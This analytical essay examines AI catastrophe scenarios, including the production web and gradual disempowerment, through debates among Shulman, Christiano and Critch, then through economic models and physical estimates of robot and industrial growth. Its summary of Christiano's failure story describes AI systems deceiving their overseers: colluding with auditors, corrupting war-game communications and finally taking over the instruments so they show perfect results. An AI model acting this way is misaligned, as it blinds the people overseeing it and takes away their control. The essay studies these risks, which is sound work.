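Shulman doubted that governments would let competition among boards continue unchecked, because a few of them could stop it. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Their AI advisers would only need to be honest to warn leaders that unregulated AI was going to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. A handful of powers could then agree on limits and accept a large economic cost while staying ahead of smaller rivals.

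Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which threatens leaders personally and soon, and contrasted it with climate policy, which requires some generosity from them toward strangers. How governments have handled slow, profitable dangers is separate evidence. Shulman said the argument would be weaker if AI let very small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could block them.

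Another commenter described how honest AI advisers could still fail. Two governments let AI systems make military decisions because the systems do so well at everything else that they seem extremely competent. The systems sincerely recommend threats that trigger automatically, and neither side can stop the resulting war in time. Shulman thought that AI good enough for governments to trust this much should also be good at forecasting that its own plan would fail. The commenter was less sure that leaders would know what their AI was bad at, especially when they were in a hurry.

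Honest advice from AIs probably does more to rule out the slow scenarios than the fast ones. In the main scenario, farmland and water take years to run down, and every director, minister and newspaper editor has an AI to ask about it. An honest AI would report that the rivers were drying up. But Shulman's argument assumes that people with power want to prevent the outcome.

### A failure story in which alignment fails

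A week after Critch's essay, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which describes a world much like the production web but gives a different reason for its collapse. AI runs factories, designs new ones and invests in them, until automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. People no longer understand what happens inside the factories, so they judge the machines by results. Investments pay out, the products are popular, and the cities are safe in elaborate war games.

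Some machines cheat early on. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the drones corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine while they let the enemy take a city. People fix each problem by improving the measurements. They penalise fraud discovered later, audit the auditors and install more cameras. The machines learn to make sure that nothing looks wrong on any instrument. For a while this also means that nothing is wrong, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

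In this scenario, machines eventually build the sensors, communications and accountability systems too. AI watchdogs that look for danger always find some, and people grow numb to their warnings. A country could shut everything down only by becoming militarily irrelevant, unless its rivals did the same. In the end the machines take control of the instruments and make them show perfect results forever, while people are dead or powerless.

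Both stories have factories that nobody understands and competition that keeps any one party from stopping alone. In Christiano's story, farmland is not depleted and dividends do not mysteriously stop, because the machines pursued good reports rather than the owners' welfare. Christiano said in the comments that every machine in the story is misaligned, so the failure does not come from interactions among machines that are trying to help people. Christiano did not present the story as a forecast. It assumes that alignment is harder, and that society handles AI more competently, than Christiano expected.

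Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the two stories were very similar. Critch's presents the disaster more as a failure to coordinate and Christiano's more as a failure of alignment, but each story requires both failures. If people solved either problem, or made it much less severe, neither story would be very plausible. Critch strongly agreed. Shah still guessed that technical researchers could do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but thought that personal interest should matter more when someone chose between the two subjects.

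If Shah is right, progress on either problem lowers the risk. Suppose each failure has a 40% chance and the two are independent. The chance of both is 16%, and reducing either one to 10% cuts that to 4%. In practice the failures are linked, since a society that can agree to slow down has more time to fix its software. Christiano accepted that better coordination makes alignment more likely to succeed, but not that coordination was the best thing for most researchers to work on.

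### Owners who accept replacement

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gives a new reason why obedient companies would stop serving people, namely that some owners would not mind. In the process Critch calls industrial dehumanization, industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, automate and grow until they can sustain themselves without people. Healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, which serve people, wither away.

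Critch calls the attitude behind this successionism, meaning acceptance that machines will replace humanity within the lifetimes of people now living. An owner may care only about getting rich before dying, or may think humanity deserves to die out. Others regard AI systems as humanity's children or fall in love with one. After talking with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were willing to accept human extinction to achieve some other goal. Critch expects 1–10% of people in general to tolerate the process of replacement and to gain power from it until they die too.

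This answers Christiano's original question, because the AI does what its owner wants and people die anyway. It also means that alignment need not fail, though Shah counted that as one of two necessary failures. But it changes the scenario from one in which worried directors can't tell what their company is doing to one in which an owner knowingly accepts human extinction, and this makes the claim that nobody intended any harm much weaker.

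A small minority would also have to overcome a majority that wants to live. Suppose people who accept replacement own 5% of the world's wealth and save 99% of their income, while everyone else saves 95%. Under the same rule as before, the minority's share rises to only about 7% by the time its wealth has grown 10,000-fold. But if everyone else saves 50%, its share rises to about 83%. Critch's argument therefore works only if the minority has some large advantage, such as much heavier reinvestment or control of the leading AI companies. The majority could also use taxes and laws to stop the minority.

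The evidence that many people think this way is thin. Critch's percentages come from personal conversations, and colleagues who raise the subject with someone known for worrying about extinction may not be typical. *Alignment and Succession: The Ideology of Successionism* (2026) describes such people as few but increasingly influential, particularly among those who shape AI development. The essay distinguishes the belief that humans should not steer the future from the belief that a universe with no humans in it could be better than this one. It treats some forms of the first belief as reasonable, such as the idea that incorruptible AI might make new kinds of government possible.

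Several readers objected that the essay attacked a caricature. One reader could imagine someone deciding that a compassionate and intelligent AI would make a better descendant than a child. Another felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. Neither proposed killing anyone, and being indifferent to the distant future is very different from letting one's neighbours run out of water.

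Leaders of AI companies have reasons to deny such views in public, whether or not they hold them. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company wants to build tools that help people, not "entities to replace them".

### Critch's probabilities

In the 2021 comments, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on control and safety this century until humanity died out against its will. Critch put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years, Critch said, as AI researchers became more willing to discuss such dangers and governments began to press for regulation.

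By 2024 Critch's estimates were far higher. Critch put the chance of extinction after losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability at about 35%, and the chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization at a further 50%, leaving a 15% chance of survival. These figures imply about a 77% chance (50 divided by 65) of extinction from the second danger if humanity survives the first. Critch placed most of the second danger between 2030 and 2040, meaning that extinction would become unavoidable in that period and the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

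These figures are one person's judgement. Critch cites long practice at forecasting, but the post includes no calculation that leads to 50% rather than 5%. The two sets of estimates also cover different periods and slightly different events, so the increase is hard to interpret. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, published the same year as the comments, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation. This figure averages over worlds where alignment fails and worlds where it succeeds, and it measures lost value rather than the chance of extinction.

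One reader of Critch's 2024 post thought that technology capable of such industrial change would probably kill everyone sooner in some other way. Critch replied that the 50% figure covers only cases in which nobody loses control of the AI beforehand. The same reader asked how human industries could keep laws in their favour once people had no economic, political or military power. Critch had no method for that and said that people must keep some of their power, which is why Critch wants to strengthen healthcare and other industries that serve them. Critch co-founded a healthcare company and so has a stake in this remedy.

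Another reader pointed out that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's money and political power. The harder task would be to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a process that takes years would leave time to use that help. This is close to Shulman's argument about honest advisers. But one reader shared Critch's view that a slow decline was at least as dangerous as an early loss of control, though this reader gave lower probabilities.

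### The same argument over gradual disempowerment

The dispute resumed in 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues argued that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop people losing influence. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, made the same case to the podcast host Robert Wiblin that August. But when a reader raised something like Christiano's objection, Duvenaud called it a good one and conceded that solving alignment might be enough.

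A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* made a stronger case for obedience. The commenter described corrigible AI as an extension of its user rather than an independent agent, more like prosthetic legs than a sedan chair. In the commenter's view, people with such AI would become more capable themselves, so they would not be handing over control at all.

That comparison is reassuring for people who own a corrigible AI. The owner of a mining company run by one could direct it in detail, keep the dividends and tell it to leave a river alone. A farmer downstream who owns no shares and no comparable AI would have none of that control, and would depend on the owner's goodwill or on a government willing to enforce water rights.

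## Economic models of firms that no longer need workers or customers

A farmer downstream of an automated mine has some protection if the mine needs people as workers or customers. In production-web scenarios, that need disappears. Economists have asked whether an economy could keep going if companies sold only to each other, and what would happen to people if machines bid against them for a resource such as land.

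### Machines as the only customers

Alexander's difficulty with the loop between the steel company and the mining-robot company was that nobody would want it. Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, gives a fairly clear answer to the separate question of whether such a loop could run at all. An input-output table lists how much each industry uses of every other industry's product. Economists can use it to calculate how much coal an economy must dig to build another thousand cars, including the coal used to make the steel in the car factory's machines.

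Here is an invented table for a loop of two industries. Everything they use wears out within one period.

| To make one unit of | Electricity used | Machines used |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Making 100 units of electricity and 82 machines uses up about 35 units of electricity and 28 machines. The loop therefore ends each period with about 2.9 times what it started with. If it reinvests everything, it grows roughly 42,000-fold in ten periods.

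The growth rate depends on the table's largest eigenvalue, λ. For this table, (λ − 0.1)² = 0.3 × 0.2, so λ is about 0.345. The loop needs that fraction of its output to reproduce itself, provided it makes electricity and machines in the right proportions. The growth factor is 1/λ, or about 2.9. If λ were above 1, the loop would use more than it made and shrink.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case in the 1930s, for any number of goods and any number of ways to make them. All surplus goes back into production, and the economy settles on a path where every good grows at the same rate. Workers appear in the model only through the food and other necessities they consume, which count as inputs like coal or steel. The mathematics still works if no production process uses workers. Von Neumann also assumed unlimited land and labour, so the model leaves out the limits of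 a real planet.

Human customers slow such an economy's growth. If people took 5% of the output in the two-industry loop, growth would fall from 2.9-fold to about 2.75-fold a period, and if they took about 65%, it would stop. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes a working economy in which machines produce only for machines, and rejects as a fallacy the idea that goods need human buyers.

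These models support the assumption of a closed loop of supply only by showing that one is possible. A real loop would need recipes for many thousands of products, and the invented table leaves out how long it takes to build a power station. Von Neumann also assumed full reinvestment, so his model doesn't explain why owners would reinvest everything instead of spending some of it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that offers one reason. In their model, AI helps to produce more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This mechanism is more definite than the accidental drift Alexander had in mind.

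Today's economy is a long way from this. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek divided US spending in 2018 between people and machines. Household consumption, counted as spending on people, was 68%. Investment, counted as spending on machines, was 18%, and government spending, which serves both, was 17%. (The total exceeds 100% because the country imported more than it exported.) The 18% includes new houses, but Korinek thinks it still understates spending on machines, because companies record most of what they spend on software and data as ordinary running costs.

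### One job that only people can do

Now suppose each new machine needs an hour of inspection by a human technician, and the technicians can work a total of 100,000 hours per period. Starting from 100 machines, the loop makes about 59,000 in the sixth period. It would make 172,000 in the seventh, but the technicians can inspect only 100,000, so production stays at that level. Electricity output also stops growing, because generating it uses up machines. After that, the economy can grow only if technicians become more numerous or more skilled, and if they inspect 3% more machines each period, output grows by 3% per period.

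Explosive growth depends heavily on the assumption of full automation. One essential job that still needs people is enough to reduce it to ordinary growth, and the people who do that job can demand high pay. But because the job limits growth, eliminating it becomes very profitable.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) builds a theory on this. Work is a bottleneck if, for output to keep growing, that work must either expand too or become infinitely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods and feeding people. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, literature and academic economics as examples. If AI can do every job with a finite amount of computing power, and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks. In the example, an hour of inspection becomes more and more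 valuable as electricity and machines become more abundant, until even a very expensive robot inspector pays for itself.

Restrepo's result supports the claim that all the work a production web needs would be automated, while people keep some of the other work. But the result depends on the first premise. A job that machines can do only badly and at great expense will eventually be automated, but one they cannot do at all will hold back growth for as long as they cannot do it.

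Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break human work into tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. Wages may rise forever if people always have a large enough supply of more complex tasks to move to, but they collapse if complexity has an upper limit, because machines eventually reach it. Kulveit and colleagues adapted these simulations to show wages rising and then collapsing before machines can do every task, so high wages during the transition would be poor evidence that people are safe.

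### Firms that lay off their own customers

Companies now sell largely to people, and workers are customers too, so automating their jobs can reduce demand. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms would keep automating even if they foresaw this.

A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving, but the whole industry shares the lost sales. With the paper's illustrative figures and a wage of $100, AI does the job for $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker used to spend half their wage on the industry's products and recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the automating firm loses only $3.50 of that and its rivals lose the rest. It also loses sales when its rivals automate. When a market has very many firms, they automate twice as many jobs as would maximise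 their combined profits.

This is good support for the idea that competition pushes firms further than their owners would like. It does not show how the firms in the stories could form a closed loop, because its firms still depend on human customers and end up poorer after laying them off. However, if a growing production web replaced some of the lost $35 with sales to other automated companies, firms would have even less reason to hold back.

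Workers' savings also pay for some of the machines that replace them, so automation could reduce its own funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and software alone can pay for further automation.

Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can become financially independent of workers while making the economy less productive, because it moves income to people who save more. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to the owners of machines, who save half. Continued automation costs $32, so the owners' savings cover $30 and workers' savings cover the other $2. Another round of automation then lowers output to $98 but raises the owners' income to $68. They now save $34, which covers the cost even if it has risen to $33.

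That weakens the objection that an economy without wages would run out of money to invest, but it is little evidence of whether people would go hungry. In this example the owners still have $34 to spend, and Edhan and Hellman show that pay in the surviving jobs can hold steady or rise while total wages shrink.

Two other models from 2026 address whether people should trade with machines at all. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a game with two people, one AI and a single unit of money. The people can pass the money back and forth by buying from each other. The AI sells something better, worth 100 to the buyer, but it buys only from itself, so money spent on it never comes back. If each purchase from the other person is worth 10, and a benefit one period later counts for 2% less, steady trade between the two people is worth about 250 to whoever starts with the money,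 so they do better to ignore the AI. In the more general model of *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), the most powerful AI agents also bring no economic benefit to people or weaker agents in equilibrium.

Paying extra to buy from a human makes economic sense only if the money comes back to the buyer. It always does when there are only two people, but in a country of fifty million, someone who pays extra for bread from a human baker will almost certainly never get that money back, so there is little reason to refuse cheaper bread from a machine. People would have to agree to keep their trade among themselves, perhaps by law. If they managed it, human-run firms could survive, which weakens the assumption that slower firms disappear, but these firms would still need fields and electricity.

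### When machines bid for land

In Korinek's account, given in the talk summary *The economics of transformative AI*, land was scarce and people were expendable for most of history. The Industrial Revolution reversed this because there were never enough workers to run all the machines. If machines can do the work, land and energy could become the scarce resources again.

In Korinek's model, people and machines alike work, need resources to keep going, and multiply when they get more than they need. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a write-up by Darden School of Business, quotes Korinek as saying that "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". Some resources, such as land, are fixed in supply.

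In the simplest model, human wages fall to the cost of running and replacing a machine that does the same work. Suppose a machine costs $20 a day to run and replace, and does the work of two people. No employer would pay a person more than $10 a day. If the machine improves until it does the work of four, the limit falls to $5, which is too little to live on if a day's food costs $8. More productive machines are also worth having in larger numbers, and they all need land. If land earns a third of all income, doubling what machines produce for the same upkeep halves the wage and quadruples the rent landowners receive.

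Korinek also works out when people could hold on in the long run if machines kept improving. Their wages and their numbers shrink toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep ownership of everything, so that machines get only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into human necessities.
- Human labour remains essential to something machines cannot do without.

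The first condition is the opposite of the stories' assumption that people lose their claims, and the third describes the technician in the earlier example. The second looks hard to meet, since machines need land and electricity. The result supports the assumption that people lose their claims, because it doesn't depend on theft or war. But the loss also depends on who owns what, and a production web with human shareholders might meet the first condition for those shareholders.

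Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz considered two ways most people could fall below subsistence. As the Darden School of Business describes them, very rich people could enhance themselves until they are in effect a separate species, or autonomous machines could separate from humanity altogether. In either case, the more productive group bids up the price of whatever is scarce. The first scenario does not require fully automated firms, because enhanced humans could outbid everyone else.

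Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. They shrink to nothing as a share of the economy, but total wages never fall below their level before the arrival of AI that can do everything. His reasoning is that if a small part of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and carried on as before, it would produce what it used to produce. If these workers could earn more in the zone than outside, the economy would be using them badly, which competitive markets should not allow. So they must be earning at least as much outside.

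But the zone would need land. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also relies on such finite resources, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Farmers who could once rent a field for $200 might have to match a data centre's offer of $20,000. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy to some extent, and adds that even without that, total income from wages and scarce resources together would rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a group, but a tenant who owns no land doesn't benefit from the land other people own.

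### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

The best-known argument that people will keep well-paid work is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics blogger Noah Smith. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could still have jobs because of comparative advantage, or what someone does best relative to the other things they could be doing. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals.

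Smith gives the example of a medical appointment. In an hour, an AI using a given amount of computing power could provide $1,000 worth of care, and a human doctor $200 worth. But the same computing power could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would earn $1,000 less, so the human doctor gets the job. Smith argues that more computing power doesn't change this, because a richer society always finds something more valuable for it to do.

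The example assumes that nobody can add more computing power for the appointment. Suppose the extra chips and electricity cost $50. Then an AI doctor is available for $50, and a person who provides a fifth as much care can charge at most $10. This is the same limit on wages as in Korinek's model. Smith acknowledges this and says the argument works only where something limits AI but not people. Chips might be such a limit, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, but energy isn't, because people need it too.

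The standard warning is the case of horses, which never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but city land and their keepers' time became worth more in other uses than in keeping horses. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a reply to the argument, adds that no law of economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly objects that comparative advantage is consistent with people doing a few leftover tasks for a fraction of their current wages.

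Smith's position has moved closer to the production-web stories. In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith writes that the economic danger of AI is less about people losing their jobs than about AI using up the land and energy they need, and favours laws to limit how much data centres take. In the essay, Smith also predicts that governments would limit or tax AI if lives were at stake. Comparative advantage therefore gives people some protection while chips are scarce, but none once machines and people compete for the same land.

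### How people starve when there is food

The economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) explains how people can starve when others outbid them for food. A person's entitlement, in Sen's sense, is everything they can legally obtain: what they grow, what they can buy with their wages or by selling what they own, and what the state gives them. People starve when their entitlement no longer includes enough food, which can happen because a harvest fails or because their work buys less food than before.

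Sen's main case was the Bengal famine of 1943, in British-ruled India. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths and Sen about 3 million, while later demographic work suggests a little over 2 million. By Sen's figures, the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

War spending set off a boom in Calcutta, and the wholesale price of rice there rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 to about 37 rupees by the following August. Farm wages lagged far behind. If a labourer's daily pay bought three kilograms of rice before the rise and did not increase, it bought little more than one kilogram afterwards. Fishermen and barbers suffered too, because their customers were spending what they had on rice. Sharecroppers, who were paid with part of the harvest,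 did better than labourers paid in cash. In Calcutta, employers and the government supplied many industrial workers with cheap food.

Historians dispute how much rice there was. Sen relied on official crop estimates, which were poor. Mark Tauger has argued from research-station records that a fungal disease destroyed much of the rice harvested in late 1942, making the shortage far worse than the official figures suggest. Cormac Ó Gráda also concludes that food was seriously short, and blames the wartime government for not making up the shortfall. If they are right, Bengal is weak evidence that a famine can happen with normal supplies. The pattern of who died is harder to dispute. People with only their labour to sell were among the first to lose their share of the harvest, whatever its size.

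The same thing could happen legally in a production web. If automated companies outbid farmers for irrigation water, food prices would rise, and people whose incomes had not kept pace could afford less food. Of the stories' assumptions, the loss of claims is therefore the most familiar from history. But the people who outbid Bengal's labourers bought the rice to eat, whereas companies that outbid farmers for land or water might grow nothing with it.

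### Who still receives the income

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the broadest version of the economic argument. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because of the work of farmers, sailors and baristas, most of whom never think about that person. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this works because the customer has money, mainly as a result of being able to do useful work. People also deliberately steer the economy by striking, boycotting and choosing where to work. If machines do the work, strikes lose their force and boycotts matter less to companies that sell mostly to one another.

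Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect companies to replace workers with AI. Firms can copy software as fast as they can buy the hardware for it, whereas a person takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes raise the cost of human workers and have few equivalents for AI. When people expect machines to take over a trade, fewer learn it, which increases the need for machines.

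They also describe how people could lose access to goods and services without being outbid for them. As people's share of spending shrinks, companies may stop maintaining what only people use. A water company that earned 98% of its revenue from factories would have little commercial reason to repair the pipes to houses. Some comforts might stay cheap even if food or housing became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of entertainment in virtual worlds, which would cost little once cognitive work is cheap.

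People could live on dividends or tax-funded payments instead of wages. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the options for an economy in which AI can do all essential work. They expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, because hardware will be harder to multiply than software. A tax on wages would then raise almost nothing. They argue that giving everyone a share of the capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on it, would work.

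In the two-industry loop, people could take most of the output without shrinking the economy, and a levy of a few per cent would barely slow its growth, much as in Christiano's example about savings. This seriously weakens the assumption that proceeds stop reaching people, if owners or governments choose to share them.

Most people now own too little capital for its returns to be enough to support them in such an economy. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The survey also assumes that AI serves human interests. If autonomous AI controlled part of the economy, the population would have no more access to its profits than to profits that go to foreign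 owners.

If food prices tripled, a basic income fixed at $1,000 a month could become inadequate, as Bengal labourers' wages did. Growiec and colleagues favour linking it to income from capital, which would make it grow with the machine economy. It might still lag behind the price of farmland if automated companies reinvested nearly all their income and prioritised buying land. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that in their model neither a basic income nor a tax on capital income changes how many jobs a firm automates, because neither changes what the firm saves by automating one more. In the model, a tax on each automated task would reduce that saving, and so the number of jobs automated.

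*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists a guaranteed subsistence income as one policy and a "human reservation," in which people would hold restricted property rights, as another. If the restriction barred people from selling or renting the land to machines, they could keep it without having to outbid anyone. Restrepo's zone without AI could then be located there. The reservation would reduce the machine economy's growth by an amount that depends on how much land, water and energy people need and how much the machines could use.

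## Physical estimates: machines, energy, land, water and air

How much land, water and energy machines would leave for people depends on how large a machine economy could become, and how quickly. No such economy exists to measure, but known figures, such as the energy needed to make a tonne of steel and the amount of oxygen in the air, are enough to rule out some versions of the production web.

### Running without people

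Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluator METR, calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep growing after a plague had killed all humans. Machines would have to run the power stations and repair whatever broke. To expand, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and make every other part from raw materials too. A production web would need the same abilities.

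Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will no longer need humans in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread through the physical world more slowly than their early success suggests. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a campus where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and looked ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Lee suspects that repairs cost too much and profits are thin. A humanoid prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body heals itself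 and can work for decades. The human hand is also hard to copy because its sense of touch is very fine.

Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, offers some evidence for this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A good enough controller can evidently do a lot with a crude hand. This is a strong reply to the worry about dexterity, but it does little to answer the worry about repairs.

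Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many human workers machines would need before they became fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough, with AI directing them through cameras and earpieces while millions of robots do the rest. Lee expects far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and other people have to climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces.

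Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine running, and much of that knowledge is hard to write down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because chips are scarce and valuable, and that more capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. The argument from profit is convincing for chips but weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers that a chip plant relies on, where Cotra is counting on general-purpose robots.

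In Restrepo's theory, where computing power keeps growing, people permanently keep an essential job only if machines cannot do it at any price. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that if computing power levels off, high costs alone can be enough to keep people in essential physical jobs. Lee's 50-year median therefore requires only that costs stay high, while "never" requires the work to be close to impossible for machines.

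### How many robots there are

Robots are still a long way from replacing manual workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. By August 2026, according to Binder, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Manufacturers make far more ordinary robot arms, about 570,000 a year, but production of these takes about eight years to double.

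Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million.

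Lee says replacing people would take 100 million to a billion robots. At 10 million a year, building the first 100 million would take ten years. Cotra's date therefore depends on output continuing to climb steeply after 2030, probably with robots doing much of the building, which Denain and Rivière leave out of their estimates.

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, work out when robots that build robots would start to multiply on their own. Their condition is

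(r / δ) × e^(K × a) > 1

where r is the number of new robots each existing robot adds per year, δ is the fraction of robots that wear out each year, and a is the size of the robot population. K measures how much more productive each robot becomes as the population grows. If K is zero, each robot simply has to build more than one replacement before it wears out. A robot that lasts five years has to add more than a fifth of a robot a year. One that lasts a week, like Lee's example of a robot with a faulty elbow motor, has to add more than 52. Durability therefore matters as much as speed of manufacture, which supports Lee's emphasis on repairs.

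Zaccone and his co-authors start from about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and use a market forecast of a billion by 2050, fewer than the 1.7 billion motor vehicles in use in 2023. Humanoids match people in number by 2050 only in a deliberately extreme scenario in which robots start building robots early. These counts understate the possible workforce of a production web because it could also use driverless diggers and fixed robot arms.

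### How fast industry could double

A robot that can replace a worker would pay for itself quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that a $100,000 humanoid would return 200% a year, so the robot population could double within months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock, which pays for itself in six weeks. But robots also need chips, electricity and factories, so the supply of those would have to grow too.

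Binder accounts for them using 2017 US input-output tables, which cover 402 industries. The method is the same as in the two-industry loop of electricity and machines. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers, every industry reinvests all its output, and nobody invents anything new. Under these assumptions, output doubles about once a year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a longer account of the same work, tests how much this result depends on its assumptions. If factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, output doubles in just under 11 months. Harder mining, a switch to renewable energy and realistic delays in delivering equipment and constructing buildings lengthen the doubling time to 1.2 years, and allowing for consumption lengthens it to about 2.2 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds improvements such as cheaper, shorter-lived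 equipment and reaches a central estimate of four to eight months.

Growth would be slower at first, because there would be few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again, since it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models an automated sector that grows rapidly from a tiny base, so total output doubles only once this sector is as large as the old economy.

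Readers of the first post raised two good objections. One thought chip production might limit growth, since it is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail. Another reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day". A third answered that owners could use the output for an arms race, or to remake the world to suit their ideology. That is possible, but much more specific than a future in which companies simply get more efficient.

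Binder's calculation gives the fastest growth that a set of production methods allows. Someone who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. If owners reinvested only a quarter of their output, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to about five. The world economy has recently taken around 25 years to double.

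### Counting doublings

If industry's use of a resource doubles at a steady rate, the time until it starts to take what people need is

years = doubling time × log₂(limit / current use)

If industry could use 32 times as much of a resource as it does now before people went short, its use could double five times (32 = 2⁵). That would take five years if use doubled every year and 125 years if it doubled every 25. Doubling the limit would add only one more doubling, so a mistake about the growth rate matters far more than a mistake about the size of the resource.

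**Fresh water.** At three litres a day each, 8.2 billion people drink about 9 cubic kilometres of water a year. People withdraw roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year for all uses, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Farms take about 2,800 of that, industry 700 and households 500. Sandra Postel and colleagues estimated in 1996 that people could reach about 12,500 cubic kilometres of the water that runs off the land each year. If farms and households kept using what they do now, industry could use about 9,200, which is 13 times its present use, or 3.7 doublings.

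This probably overstates the room for growth, because it leaves no river water for fish and wetlands. Water is also expensive to move, so one region can run dry while another has plenty. On the other hand, factories return much of the water they use for cooling. In any case, crops would fail for lack of irrigation long before drinking water ran short.

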